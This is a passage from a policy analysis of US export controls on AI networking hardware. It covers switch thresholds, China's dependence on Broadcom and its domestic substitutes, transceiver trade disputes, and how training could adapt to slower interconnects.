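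A follow-up study found the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past" (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, 1998). The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, listed better interconnects and the networking of small computers among the study's reasons. Buyers soon had many cluster networks to choose from. *Cluster Interconnect Overview* (Bode, Hill and Benjegerdes, 2004) compared six types: two speeds of Ethernet, Myrinet, SCI, Quadrics and InfiniBand. By then, the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* defined high-performance computers to include clusters of easily available workstations or personal computers.

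### How 4A003.g fell behind

Paragraph 4A003.g dates from this period of computer controls. Like most national-security entries on the US list, it follows the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agree on common export controls by consensus. The Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001) shows that it covered equipment specially designed to connect computers externally at more than 1.25 Gbyte/s. It already exempted network adapters, listed as "network access controllers".

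The limit was probably once 80 Mbyte/s, which would mean it had risen about sixteenfold by 2001. A less strict entry on the 2001 list, 4A994.j, has the same wording and exemptions but a limit of 80 Mbyte/s, and BIS has often kept old limits in anti-terrorism entries after relaxing those in stricter entries.

The new limit equalled 10 Gb/s, the speed of the next generation of Ethernet. Myrinet links of the time ran at about 2 Gb/s in each direction, so a buyer could build a cluster with them and stay well below the limit.

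*Category 4*, a copy of the computer entries archived in September 2008, still gives the limit as 1.25 Gbyte/s. By then the list no longer included 4A003.d, an entry for fast graphics processors, so the United States had dropped a specific control on graphics chips several years before they became the main hardware for AI.

Regulators updated the limit for whole computers much more often. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) doubled it from 1.5 to 3.0 weighted teraflops, a newer measure of computing speed, bringing it to four times its 2008 level. The same rule raised a limit on telecommunications technology from 50 to 120 Gbit/s because new industry standards had exceeded the old figure. It also removed a control on fault-tolerant computers because the feature had become common, but it left 4A003.g unchanged.

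The limit in 4A003.g is now 2.0 Gbyte/s per link in one direction, 60% above the 2001 figure. Over roughly the same period, the fastest common Ethernet ports have gone from 10 to 800 Gb/s, an eightyfold increase.

The wording has also narrowed since 2001, when it covered equipment designed to connect computers. It now covers only equipment designed to aggregate their performance. A government that wanted to use 4A003.g for AI would have to update the speed threshold and replace the "specially designed" test with a measurable one.

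### What has changed since the 1990s

Goodman and colleagues listed properties that make a computer easy or hard to control. By most of them, a modern switch is harder to control than a 1990s supercomputer.

| Property | Easier to control | A top-end switch today |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Needs a special room and cooling | Fits in a standard rack |
| Age | No second-hand market yet | Older models are reaching the second-hand market |
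| Expansion | Needs the manufacturer's staff | The buyer can add switches one at a time |
| Number in use | A few hundred at most | Tens of thousands sold per quarter |
| Distribution | Direct from the manufacturer | Often through several companies |
| Entry price | Above about $500,000 | About $66,000 to $80,000 |

Switches with 800 Gb/s ports made up 35.8% of the $10.0 billion in data-centre switch sales in one quarter of early 2026, or about $3.6 billion. At the prices in AMD's cost comparison, that is roughly 45,000 to 54,000 switches. Manufacturers told Goodman and colleagues that tracking became difficult at somewhere between 200 and several thousand units.

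However, far fewer companies can now make the key component, the switch chip. In the 1990s, a small company like Myricom could design a competitive cluster network, and a buyer who was refused one product could choose another. Today, four companies design nearly all the fast switch chips outside China, and they depend on TSMC to make the best ones. Goodman and colleagues also treated the number of original sources as a factor in controllability. On that factor, switch chips look much more like the old supercomputers than like the networks that connected workstations.

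Demand has also changed. Many of the military applications in the 1995 study needed less than 1,000 Mtops, so as the threshold rose to keep up with the market, controls soon stopped covering the computers they required. Frontier AI training tends to use the largest clusters that developers can afford. A threshold that rose with each generation of switches could therefore still affect the most ambitious projects, though it would free older hardware for smaller ones.

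A limit on networking equipment would also need frequent revision. Switch-chip capacity has doubled about every three years, so a limit of 51.2 Tb/s that at first covers only the top of the market will cover ordinary equipment a few years later. Goodman and colleagues recommended annual reviews. The reviews would also need a clear standard. GAO reported in *Export Controls* that it could not assess the computer thresholds of July 1999 because neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", the two terms the government had used to justify them.

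### Rules based on the device or on its use

A rule based on the device's properties is easier to apply because the seller can read the capacity from a data sheet, a customs officer can check the model number, and neither has to know what the buyer plans to do. To reduce the effect on ordinary business, the government could allow each buyer a small number of switches without a licence. Twelve switches of 51.2 Tb/s, for example, can connect 512 accelerators at 400 Gb/s each without blocking. Most companies would never need more, and large cloud and telecoms companies could apply for a general authorisation.

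Front companies could exploit such an allowance. A cluster of 8,192 accelerators needs 192 of these switches, which 16 companies could acquire by buying 12 each. An allowance per buyer would work only if sellers reported their sales and BIS compared the reports to find linked companies. It would also burden large cloud companies, which would need approval even for switches that only carry web traffic.

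A rule based on use avoids that burden. It could require a licence when the exporter knows that switches or adapters will connect accelerators whose combined performance exceeds a set limit. Web hosts could then buy the fastest switches without a licence, and AI developers could not escape the rule by dividing ports or using smaller chips. Because the limit would not depend on the speed of network equipment, new switches would not make it obsolete. BIS already uses a similar limit, equal to about 760 H200s, in its rule on rented computing.

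Such a rule would be hard to apply because the seller may not know what the switches are for. A network for 760 accelerators needs only about 18 switches of 51.2 Tb/s, and a web company could easily order that many. The rule would work better for very large clusters. The example in AMD's comparison has 32,000 GPUs and 1,500 switches, and a seller would find it hard to mistake an order for that many switches for an ordinary one unless the buyer split it among many suppliers.

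The supercomputer controls also restricted use after the sale. Depending on the country, the safeguards could include 24-hour surveillance, audits of computer activity and limits on who could enter the site. Manufacturers helped enforce these safeguards because their staff serviced the machines and could see how customers used them. By contrast, a buyer of white-box switches may never meet anyone from the company that designed the chip.

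Vetting the data centre is a more practical modern version. BIS has an authorisation called Data Center Validated End User, which lets approved data centres receive AI chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Extending it to switches would give large cloud companies a simple way to buy them for any purpose. BIS could then combine the two approaches. A capacity limit would determine which switches to check, and the buyer's identity, order size and accelerators would determine which sales need a licence. The capacity limit would not have to separate AI from ordinary networking on its own, so it could be low enough to make substitution expensive. Cloud and telecoms companies would have more paperwork, and the rule would still depend on their telling the truth about what they connect.

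## How far does China depend on foreign networking hardware, and can it replace it?

Broadcom, an American company, could account for as much as 90% of the switches in use in China's state-run data centres, according to Reuters' *China surveys Broadcom switch use in state data centers, FT reports* (2026). In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that SASAC, the commission that oversees China's state-owned companies, had been surveying how widely those data centres use Broadcom's switches. SASAC may now tell the data centres informally to cut back. The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify its report.

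The 90% figure is an upper estimate and probably refers to chips rather than brands. Chinese manufacturers such as H3C and Ruijie build switches around Broadcom's chips, so a state data centre could buy only Chinese-branded switches and still depend on Broadcom.

The survey covers only data centres under state control, so it leaves out those run by private companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which train many of China's best-known models. These companies are very large buyers. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of China's data centres at more than 24 gigawatts and finds that the largest cloud company leases a fifth of it. No comparable figure exists for the switches in private data centres, but in 2024 Alibaba's engineers described a training network that used single-chip switches of 51.2 Tb/s. Only foreign chips offered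 that capacity when Alibaba built the network.

Beijing restricted foreign accelerators long before it turned to switches. In November 2025 it ordered new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to eWeek's *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers* (2025). State-backed data centres also had to stop buying from NVIDIA but could still buy Broadcom-based switches. Either officials saw less risk in switches, or they knew that Chinese suppliers could not yet replace the foreign ones. The survey suggests that officials now see the risk, but it contains little about the suppliers.

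### Chinese switches, chips and adapters

Huawei is the strongest of those suppliers. It sold $895 million of Ethernet switches in early 2026, but much of that equipment went into offices and telecoms networks. The sales are therefore better evidence that Huawei can make and support switches in volume than that it can match Broadcom in AI clusters.

Centec, based in Suzhou, is the main Chinese company that sells Ethernet switch chips to other manufacturers. Its fastest line, Arctic, reaches 25.6 Tb/s and supports ports of up to 800 Gb/s. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 is two generations ahead and has four times the capacity. In 2025 Centec told investors that customers were gradually starting to use the Arctic chips. Centec's total revenue in 2024 was about 1.1 billion yuan ($150 million), while data centres worldwide now spend $10 billion a quarter on finished Ethernet switches. Centec would have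 to grow many times over to supply the state data centres alone.

ZTE, a telecoms manufacturer, designs switch chips for its own equipment. In 2025 it announced Lingyun, a switch chip for scale-up networks. An announcement is much weaker evidence than a sale, and Lingyun does not yet have the track record of Huawei's chip.

Adapters are less of a problem for buyers of Huawei's accelerators. Each Ascend 910C, the accelerator in Huawei's current large system, has built-in RDMA ports totaling 400 Gb/s, so it needs no separate NVIDIA adapter to exchange gradients. Alibaba also designs adapters for its cloud. Companies that use accelerators from smaller Chinese designers have a harder time because they have to find adapters and switches elsewhere and make them work together.

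### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C accelerators across 16 racks. According to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*, its performance rivals that of competing NVIDIA systems, but it needs five times as many chips and much more energy.

Huawei's engineers described the network in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo and colleagues, 2025). Each of the 48 servers holds eight accelerators and seven switch chips. Each switch chip in a server belongs to a separate plane and has one link to each of that plane's 16 further switch chips, which are in other racks. A link carries 28 GB/s in each direction, so a server can send 7 × 16 × 28 = 3,136 GB/s to the rest of the system, or 392 GB/s per accelerator. An accelerator can therefore send data to any other in the system nearly as fast as to one in its own server.

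The system therefore contains 48 × 7 = 336 switch chips in the servers and 7 × 16 = 112 in the second layer, for a total of 448, or more than one per accelerator. Each second-layer chip has 48 ports of 28 GB/s, which gives it a capacity of about 10.8 Tb/s, roughly a tenth of a Tomahawk 6's. Huawei has made up for the small capacity of its switch chips by using hundreds of them, just as it has connected more accelerators to make up for their weakness.

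The CloudMatrix 384 also uses many optical transceivers. NVIDIA keeps its NVLink connections inside one rack, where copper cables are enough, but Huawei's links cross 16 racks, so they need fibre with a transceiver at each end. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the system has 6,912 transceivers of 400 Gb/s, or 18 per accelerator, with 5,376 serving the scale-up network and 1,536 the scale-out network.

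The same firm estimated that the system drew about 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, the leading rack at the time. Huawei's system could perform 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, and NVIDIA's could perform 180 quadrillion. Huawei's system therefore needed 3.9 times the power for 1.7 times the computing, or 2.3 times as much energy per operation.

Most of the extra energy goes into the accelerators. If each of the 6,912 transceivers draws 6 to 10 watts, together they draw 41 to 69 kilowatts, or 7% to 12% of the CloudMatrix's total. Enough NVIDIA racks to match the CloudMatrix would draw about 242 kilowatts, which is 317 less. Over a year, the difference comes to 2.8 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $220,000 at an assumed 8 cents each. That is a small sum for the owner of 384 accelerators, and the Chinese government has lowered it further by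 subsidising energy for data centres that use less efficient domestic chips, according to MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips*.

### Larger systems and fewer switches

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said at the company's conference in September 2025 that it had deployed more than 300 CloudMatrix-class systems for over 20 customers. That would be at least 115,000 accelerators if every system were full. Xu also promised much larger systems of the same kind. He said the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 accelerators in 160 cabinets, would arrive in the last quarter of 2026, and the Atlas 960, with 15,488 accelerators, a year later.

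| System | Accelerators | Scale-up bandwidth per accelerator, both directions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 3.6 TB/s | 0.26 PB/s |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.78 TB/s | 0.30 PB/s |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD (planned for late 2026) | 8,192 | 2 TB/s | 16 PB/s |
| Huawei Atlas 960 SuperPoD (planned for late 2027) | 15,488 | 2.2 TB/s | 34 PB/s |

A CloudMatrix accelerator has less than a quarter of the bandwidth of a GPU in NVIDIA's current rack, though the whole system has slightly more. The planned systems narrow the gap per accelerator and have far more bandwidth in total, but these figures come from a product announcement. Larger systems also fail more often because they have more parts, so a pod of 8,192 accelerators needs either many spares or software that quickly works around failures.

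Huawei has also designed a network that needs far fewer switches. *UB-Mesh* (Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a layout in which accelerators connect mostly to one another. Each rack holds 64 accelerators in an eight-by-eight grid, and each accelerator links directly to the seven others in its row and the seven others in its column. Sixteen racks, arranged in a four-by-four grid, form a pod of 1,024 accelerators. Each rack links to the three others in its row and the three others in its column. The design uses large switches only to connect pods.

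This works because most training traffic passes between accelerators that share a small part of the job. If software places those accelerators next to each other, short electrical cables can carry most of the data. Liao and colleagues estimated that their design would use 98% fewer high-radix switches and 93% fewer optical modules than a conventional network with full bandwidth everywhere, and would train within about 7% of that network's speed. Those estimates come from simulations by the company that developed the design. Jobs that send data between distant accelerators would also slow down more, because their traffic has to pass through other accelerators on the way.

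UB-Mesh still needs small switch chips in each rack to link the rack's accelerators to processors and to other racks, but these are the kind of switch chip that China can make most easily.

### What Chinese foundries can make

Broadcom's own history gives a rough guide to the manufacturing process that each generation of switch chip needs.

| Capacity of one chip | Broadcom's product | TSMC process |
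|---|---|---|
| 12.8 Tb/s | Tomahawk 3 | 16 nm |
| 25.6 Tb/s | Tomahawk 4 | 7 nm |
| 51.2 Tb/s | Tomahawk 5 | 5 nm |
| 102.4 Tb/s | Tomahawk 6 | 3 nm |

SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes chips with a process roughly equivalent to TSMC's 7 nm. It lacks the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for its newest processes, so it has to pattern the finest layers several times with older equipment, which raises costs and lowers the share of chips that work. The fastest switch chip that a Chinese designer could expect to have made in China in quantity is therefore about 25.6 Tb/s. Reaching 51.2 Tb/s would take a very large chip that uses a lot of power, or several smaller chips in a single switch, as in NVIDIA's Quantum-X800.

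Low yields would matter little for scale-out switches. Suppose a switch chip measures 800 square millimetres, close to the largest a lithography machine can print in one piece. About 65 fit on a standard wafer, and if only one in five works, each wafer gives 13 working chips. A cluster of 8,192 accelerators with three tiers of 25.6 Tb/s switches needs about 640 chips, or about 50 wafers. A foundry that produces thousands of advanced wafers a month could easily spare that many.

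Scale-up switches take much more silicon. At the CloudMatrix ratio, 8,192 accelerators would need over 9,500 switch chips. An Ascend 910C has two large dies, so if each switch chip is half the size of one die, switches would make up a little over a fifth of the system's silicon. If both were made on the same production line, making more switch chips would mean making fewer accelerators. Huawei could reduce this trade-off by using an older process for the switch chips, since Broadcom reached 12.8 Tb/s at 16 nm and Huawei's chips need less bandwidth. But the links would be harder to build on an older process, because Huawei's appear to run at about 112 Gb/s per lane, twice the speed of those on Broadcom's 16 nm chip. Huawei has not said who makes its switch chips or what process they use.

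Export rules stop most Chinese designers from simply going to TSMC. Huawei has been on the US Entity List since 2019, and since 2020 a special foreign direct product rule has stopped foundries abroad from using American technology to make its chips without a licence. Chinese designers that are not on the list face the foundry rule described earlier, which makes TSMC presume that a fast switch chip is a restricted AI accelerator. These restrictions push designers towards SMIC, which gains business and experience. Older processes such as 28 nm remain open and are good enough for office switches.

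Design may hold Chinese firms back for longer than manufacturing. The leading licensors of ready-made SerDes circuits are American. Adapting software also takes time, because cloud companies have spent years tuning their networks to how Broadcom's chips manage queues and report congestion. A new chip can pass every laboratory test and still perform poorly when thousands of accelerators send data at once. An open software layer that hides the differences between chips makes the change easier, but an operator would still want months of trials before trusting a large training job to the new chip.

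### Optical transceivers

In optical transceivers, by contrast, the United States depends on China. Martindale (2026), in *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*, puts China's share of the world market at 56%. Stanciuc (2026), in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*, cites two research firms: Counterpoint, which puts the share at nearly two-thirds, and LightCounting, which counts seven Chinese companies among the ten largest suppliers. Whichever share is right, American cloud companies could not quickly replace their Chinese suppliers. The two largest Chinese suppliers, Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, sell to the biggest American cloud companies.

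AI clusters use these modules in very large numbers. The two-tier network of 8,192 accelerators has 8,192 links from accelerators to leaf switches and another 8,192 from leaf to spine switches. If every link is optical, with a transceiver at each end, the network needs 32,768 transceivers, or four per accelerator. A third tier raises that to six per accelerator, so a data centre with several hundred thousand accelerators can need millions.

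The US government is nevertheless trying to reduce US dependence on Chinese hardware. On 22 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, voted to bar sales of devices containing key hardware from Chinese firms on its security list (CNA, *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms*, 2026). Huawei and ZTE are on the list, so their switch chips are unlikely to reach American buyers inside other companies' equipment. In early August Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new models of Chinese transceivers, because officials feared that Beijing could use them to steal data, plant malware or disrupt data centres. Zhongji Innolight's shares fell as much as 16% in a day. China said it would respond if necessary (Morales, *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech*, 2026).

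American companies objected most. The Information Technology Industry Council, a lobbying group, asked the FCC on 13 August to leave transceivers off its blacklist, and Microsoft and a few others met White House officials. John Miller, the council's general counsel, said cloud companies had already bought many of the AI chips they needed and that these might sit unused without transceivers, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026). Miller was arguing for the council's members, but the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says the two American alternatives, Coherent and Lumentum, lack the capacity to replace the Chinese companies.

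As of 11 November, the FCC was still working on the ban and had not commented on it publicly. Officials were considering a version that would cover only 3.2 Tb/s transceivers. Morgan Stanley expects manufacturers to increase production of those in 2028 and data centres to install them widely in 2029, so such a ban would not affect current purchases and would give American suppliers two or three years to expand. A separate bipartisan bill, introduced in September, would keep Chinese transceivers out of sensitive federal systems.

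The delay is some evidence that China's position in optics already restrains American policy. Zhou (2026), in *Small Agency, Big Reach*, reports a Chinese institute's argument that the White House has turned to the FCC because the Commerce Department's tools are too blunt. The institute says Washington wants to avoid another confrontation like the one over a BIS rule that extended the Entity List to subsidiaries, and to protect its supply of Chinese goods such as rare earths and optical modules. The argument fits the 3.2 Tb/s threshold well, though industry lobbying alone could explain the threshold too.

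If China cut off supply, its manufacturers would lose some of their best customers, and Washington could retaliate by withholding the Marvell and Broadcom signal-processing chips that many of their faster modules contain. Huawei seems to have prepared for losing access to these chips. SemiAnalysis reported that the company's CloudMatrix 384 uses a simpler type of transceiver without a signal processor.

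### The Mellanox case

Beijing has more direct influence over NVIDIA's networking business. NVIDIA's $6.9 billion purchase of Mellanox needed China's approval because both companies had large sales there. China's market regulator, SAMR, approved the purchase on 16 April 2020 after a year-long review. According to Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020), SAMR's investigation focused largely on what the combined company could do by selling two kinds of product together.

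SAMR attached seven conditions, two of which it kept confidential. One required both companies to keep supplying Chinese customers with GPUs and network equipment, Fortune (2024) reported. Others banned forced bundling, unreasonable trading terms and discrimination against customers who bought the products separately, according to Capital Brief's *China targets Nvidia with antitrust action over Mellanox deal*.

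American export controls made the supply condition hard to meet. Heise's *China* points out that NVIDIA likes to sell whole servers with the networking inside, but is not allowed to export many of them to China. SAMR opened an investigation in December 2024 and issued a one-sentence preliminary finding in September 2025 that NVIDIA had not complied. PBS reported that SAMR announced further investigation but no penalty.

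SAMR could fine NVIDIA up to 10% of its previous year's revenue, according to Caixin Global (2025). If SAMR counted only sales in China, the maximum would be $580 million, based on the $5.8 billion NVIDIA earned there in its 2023 fiscal year. NVIDIA could easily pay that. A fine on worldwide revenue would be many times larger. Keeping the case open may be more useful to Beijing than either fine, because it can save the penalty to answer a new American control.

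NVIDIA can still legally sell many switches and adapters to China, so it can argue that it meets part of the supply condition. A US ban on exporting network equipment to China would remove that argument and leave NVIDIA unable to obey both governments.

The case may also affect how easily Washington could enforce a ban. In December 2026 John Moolenaar, chair of the US House committee on China, said that to win China's approval, NVIDIA had agreed not to move critical technology to the United States. Moolenaar attributed this to a private interview with NVIDIA's general counsel but did not say which technology the promise covered or whether it still applies, according to *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026). NVIDIA declined to comment. If the promise covers Mellanox's designs, some of NVIDIA's network products are more likely to fall outside BIS's ordinary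 authority.

### Denial now or replacement sooner

The case for denial is that an abrupt ban would catch buyers before Centec or ZTE could supply comparable chips in volume. This assumes that Broadcom's chips really are in most of China's state data centres and that the private cloud companies use them too. Huawei could not fill the whole gap at once, and some cloud companies would hesitate to depend on it because it competes with them. A ban would also set back accelerators from Hygon and Cambricon, which many Chinese companies were evaluating according to a survey that Fortune (2026) described, because neither company has a network like Huawei's to sell with its accelerators.

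However, much of the damage would be to systems not used for advanced AI. The 90% figure covers state data centres, which run government services and ordinary business software as well as AI. The developers of China's most advanced models are mostly private companies, which have more money and better engineers than a provincial data centre and could stockpile switches more easily.

There is strong evidence that China is already replacing foreign accelerators, but the evidence for switches is weaker. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets from NVIDIA to Chinese suppliers in response to new American restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). The Chinese government plans to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) on data centres over five years. If a tenth of that went on networking, Chinese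 suppliers could compete for almost $6 billion a year, about 40 times Centec's revenue in 2024.

Companies that buy accelerators will get some of their switches in the same purchase. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 includes 448 Huawei switch chips, much as NVIDIA's racks include NVLink. Controls on AI chips are therefore already moving part of China's networking market to domestic suppliers, even without any control on switches.

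A US ban would speed up the shift to Chinese hardware most among private companies. If SASAC issues its guidance, state data centres will probably move away from Broadcom whatever Washington does. Private companies still buy Broadcom-based switches because they work better or cost less. A ban would send these companies to Chinese chip designers, who need demanding customers to improve and now have too few.

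Denying China foreign networking hardware would probably cause real disruption for a few years and then leave the United States with less influence than it has now. The disruption would be greatest if the ban came without warning, and would shrink with every year that SASAC's campaign continues. But a ban before 2028 or 2029 would come while American data centres still depend on Chinese transceivers, when Beijing could do the most harm in return.

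## Would denying this hardware stop large training runs?

A buyer that already has accelerators could probably still train large models without the newest switches and adapters, but more slowly and at a higher cost. It could use a larger number of older switches, accept slower links, cable its servers directly to each other, or choose a training method that exchanges less data.

Suppose a buyer has 8,192 accelerators in 1,024 servers and is training a model with 100 billion parameters. Each copy of the model occupies 64 accelerators, so there are 128 copies. The computing in each training step takes 10 seconds.

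### Older switches

At 400 Gb/s per port, this buyer needs 192 switches with 128 ports each, or 640 with 64 ports each, because 64-port switches require a third tier. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* estimates the cost of a network of 64-port switches at about $4,390 per endpoint in two tiers and $7,500 in three. For 8,192 endpoints, the third tier adds about $25 million, or 8% of the price of the accelerators at an assumed $40,000 each.

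The third tier also increases power use. It adds two transceivers per accelerator, and at 6 to 10 watts each, the added transceivers draw 100 to 160 kilowatts in total. If an older switch draws 1 kilowatt and a newer one 1.5, the switches add another 350 kilowatts. The total increase is 4% to 5% of the servers' power draw, at about 10 kilowatts per server.

The extra delay hardly matters. A packet crosses at most five switches instead of three, which adds about a microsecond if each switch takes half a microsecond. A ring all-reduce among 128 copies has 254 rounds, so the whole exchange takes about a quarter of a millisecond longer.

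DeepSeek avoided the third tier by splitting its network into planes, connecting each of a server's eight adapters to a different two-tier network. For 8,192 accelerators, each of the eight networks would have 1,024 endpoints and 48 switches, for a total of 384 switches. Data going from one network to another first crosses NVLink inside a server. DeepSeek compared this design with a single network on 2,048 GPUs and found no real difference in training speed, with steps taking 19.93 and 19.95 seconds respectively. A buyer without 128-port switches would need twice as many switches, but its training might not slow down.

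### Slower links

Older adapters could have a larger effect. The gradient of the 100-billion-parameter model is 200 GB at 16 bits per value, so by the ring formula each accelerator sends about 6.25 GB per step.

| Link per accelerator | Time for the all-reduce | Step length with no overlap | Step length with full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 0.125 s | 10.1 s | 10 s |
| 100 Gb/s | 0.5 s | 10.5 s | 10 s |
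| 25 Gb/s | 2 s | 12 s | 10 s |
| 10 Gb/s | 5 s | 15 s | 10 s |
| 1 Gb/s | 50 s | 60 s | 50 s |

Real training falls between the last two columns, because accelerators can send the gradients of some layers while still computing others. Even at 25 Gb/s, the speed of many ordinary servers' ports, the step takes at most a fifth longer, which is equivalent to losing a sixth of the accelerators. The buyer could reduce this delay by processing more data before each exchange, although very large batches use data less efficiently.

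Larger models need more bandwidth. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate that the gradients of a 671-billion-parameter model total 1.34 TB per step. If 72 accelerators share each copy of the model, each one sends about 37 GB, which takes 12 seconds at 25 Gb/s. A 10-second step could then take more than twice as long.

These figures cover only data parallelism. Tensor parallelism needs far more bandwidth, but it normally stays inside the scale-up network, which comes with the accelerators in complete racks or servers. Mixture-of-experts models are the harder case. Each layer contains many small networks called experts, and each token (a word or part of a word) goes to only a few of them. When the experts are on different servers, an arrangement called expert parallelism, tokens have to cross the scale-out network in every layer.

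In DeepSeek-V3's training, this means each GPU sends up to 315 GB per step, 50 times as much as in the simpler example, assuming the backward pass sends as much as the forward pass. The model's published speeds imply that each step processes about 63 million tokens, or 30,700 per GPU. In each layer, a token's data consist of about 7,000 values, which travel to the experts at one byte each and return at two. DeepSeek limits each token to four servers, so each token adds up to 84 KB of traffic per layer, or about 5 MB over the 61 layers of the forward pass.

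At 400 Gb/s, this communication takes about 6 seconds, which DeepSeek could mostly overlap with 20 seconds of computing. At 100 Gb/s it would take 25 seconds, longer than the whole step. At 25 Gb/s it would take 100 seconds, so training would run at about a fifth of its normal speed. Denying fast adapters would therefore slow the training of a large mixture-of-experts model much more than that of a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

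A buyer could avoid most of this harm by keeping all the experts for one copy of the model inside a rack with fast links. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism typically involve dozens or low hundreds of accelerators. NVIDIA's racks have 72 accelerators and Huawei's CloudMatrix has 384. A buyer with only eight-GPU servers would find this much harder.

### How DeepSeek adapted

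DeepSeek-V3 is the best example of a developer working around an interconnect restriction. The H800's NVLink bandwidth is 400 GB/s counting both directions, or 200 GB/s each way, of which DeepSeek could use about 160 GB/s. Each 400 Gb/s network adapter delivered about 40 GB/s in practice. Links inside a server were still about four times as fast as links between servers, and DeepSeek designed the model around that ratio.

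In the layout DeepSeek's engineers describe, the model's 256 experts form eight groups of 32, each on its own server. Each token goes to eight of these experts, which could be on eight different servers. DeepSeek changed the selection rule so that a token's experts are on at most four servers. The adapter sends one copy of the token to each of those servers, and NVLink passes it on to the right GPUs. This at least halves the worst-case traffic between servers.

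Besides giving up tensor parallelism, DeepSeek sent tokens to the experts in 8-bit form and scheduled communication to overlap with computing. As a result, up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU were busy moving data instead of training the model. The engineers also tried a more compact number format for network traffic but abandoned it because encoding and decoding could have made each exchange take 50% to 100% longer.

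DeepSeek's cluster still ran at about 44% of its GPUs' peak 16-bit speed. This figure somewhat overstates its efficiency, because much of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers, which the GPUs process faster. Even so, the restriction on NVLink did not prevent DeepSeek from training a leading model.

DeepSeek's experience is weaker evidence about switches and adapters, because the company could still buy them and used a fast InfiniBand network to make up for its slower NVLink. If the export rules had also restricted InfiniBand, DeepSeek might have trained a smaller or denser model, or trained the same one more slowly.

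DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but the company installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". The supply of accelerators limited the size of the cluster well before the supply of switches would have.

### Clusters without switches

Amazon's Trainium2 systems join up to 64 chips with fixed cables instead of switches, much as Google's early TPU pods did. A buyer of GPU servers could also plug ordinary adapters directly into each other.

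In the 8,192-accelerator example, each copy of the model occupies a group of eight servers, each with eight 400 Gb/s adapters. Seven of a server's adapters could connect to the other seven servers in its group, with one cable per pair. The eighth adapter, split into two 200 Gb/s ports, could connect to the matching servers in two neighbouring groups. These links would form eight rings of 128 servers, and each ring would combine an eighth of the gradient.

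This layout keeps seven-eighths of the normal bandwidth inside each group for traffic such as expert parallelism. Eight accelerators share one adapter for traffic between groups, so the all-reduce takes 1 second instead of 0.125. A 10-second step would take at most 11 seconds. The buyer would still need an ordinary network to load data and save the model, but cheap switches would be enough for that.

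Reliability would be a bigger problem than speed. If each server works 99.9% of the time, about one of the 1,024 would be down at any moment. A failed server would stop its group and break one of the rings, and a technician would have to move cables to bring in a spare. The wiring would also suit only models that fit on eight servers. Amazon moved to a switched network for Trainium3, which suggests that switches are worth their price to a company that can get them. This layout is a fallback for a buyer that can't, and it still requires fast adapters.

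### Training that communicates less

A buyer can also switch to a training method that exchanges less data. The best-known is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps without contacting the others. It then subtracts its new parameters from the old ones and sends the difference. A second optimiser treats the average of these differences as a gradient and uses it to update the shared model. With H = 100, the sites exchange about a hundredth as much data as in ordinary data parallelism.

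The original method still sends an update the size of the whole model in one burst, so the sites need fast links for a short time. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which copies don't have to wait for each other. The model has 24 fragments, and each copy sends one per step. A central program on ordinary processors combines whatever has arrived, so a slow or broken site doesn't stop the rest.

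Google's tests showed little loss of quality. With eight copies, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for ordinary training. On vision benchmarks it scored 58.8%, compared with 58.7% for ordinary training. A mixture-of-experts model that uses 2.8 billion parameters per token scored 67.9% on text, compared with 68.4%.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) announced that Google had also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions connected at only 2 to 5 Gb/s. This was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same kind of link. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gb/s, compared with 198 Gb/s for conventional training. The announcement doesn't give separate benchmark scores for the 12-billion-parameter model.

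*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test outside Google. Volunteers trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet, with at most 20 participants contributing at once, each usually using eight B200 GPUs. They exchanged updates every 30 steps. Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, and carried most of the remainder forward to the next round. This compression shrank each update from 288 GB to about 2 GB.

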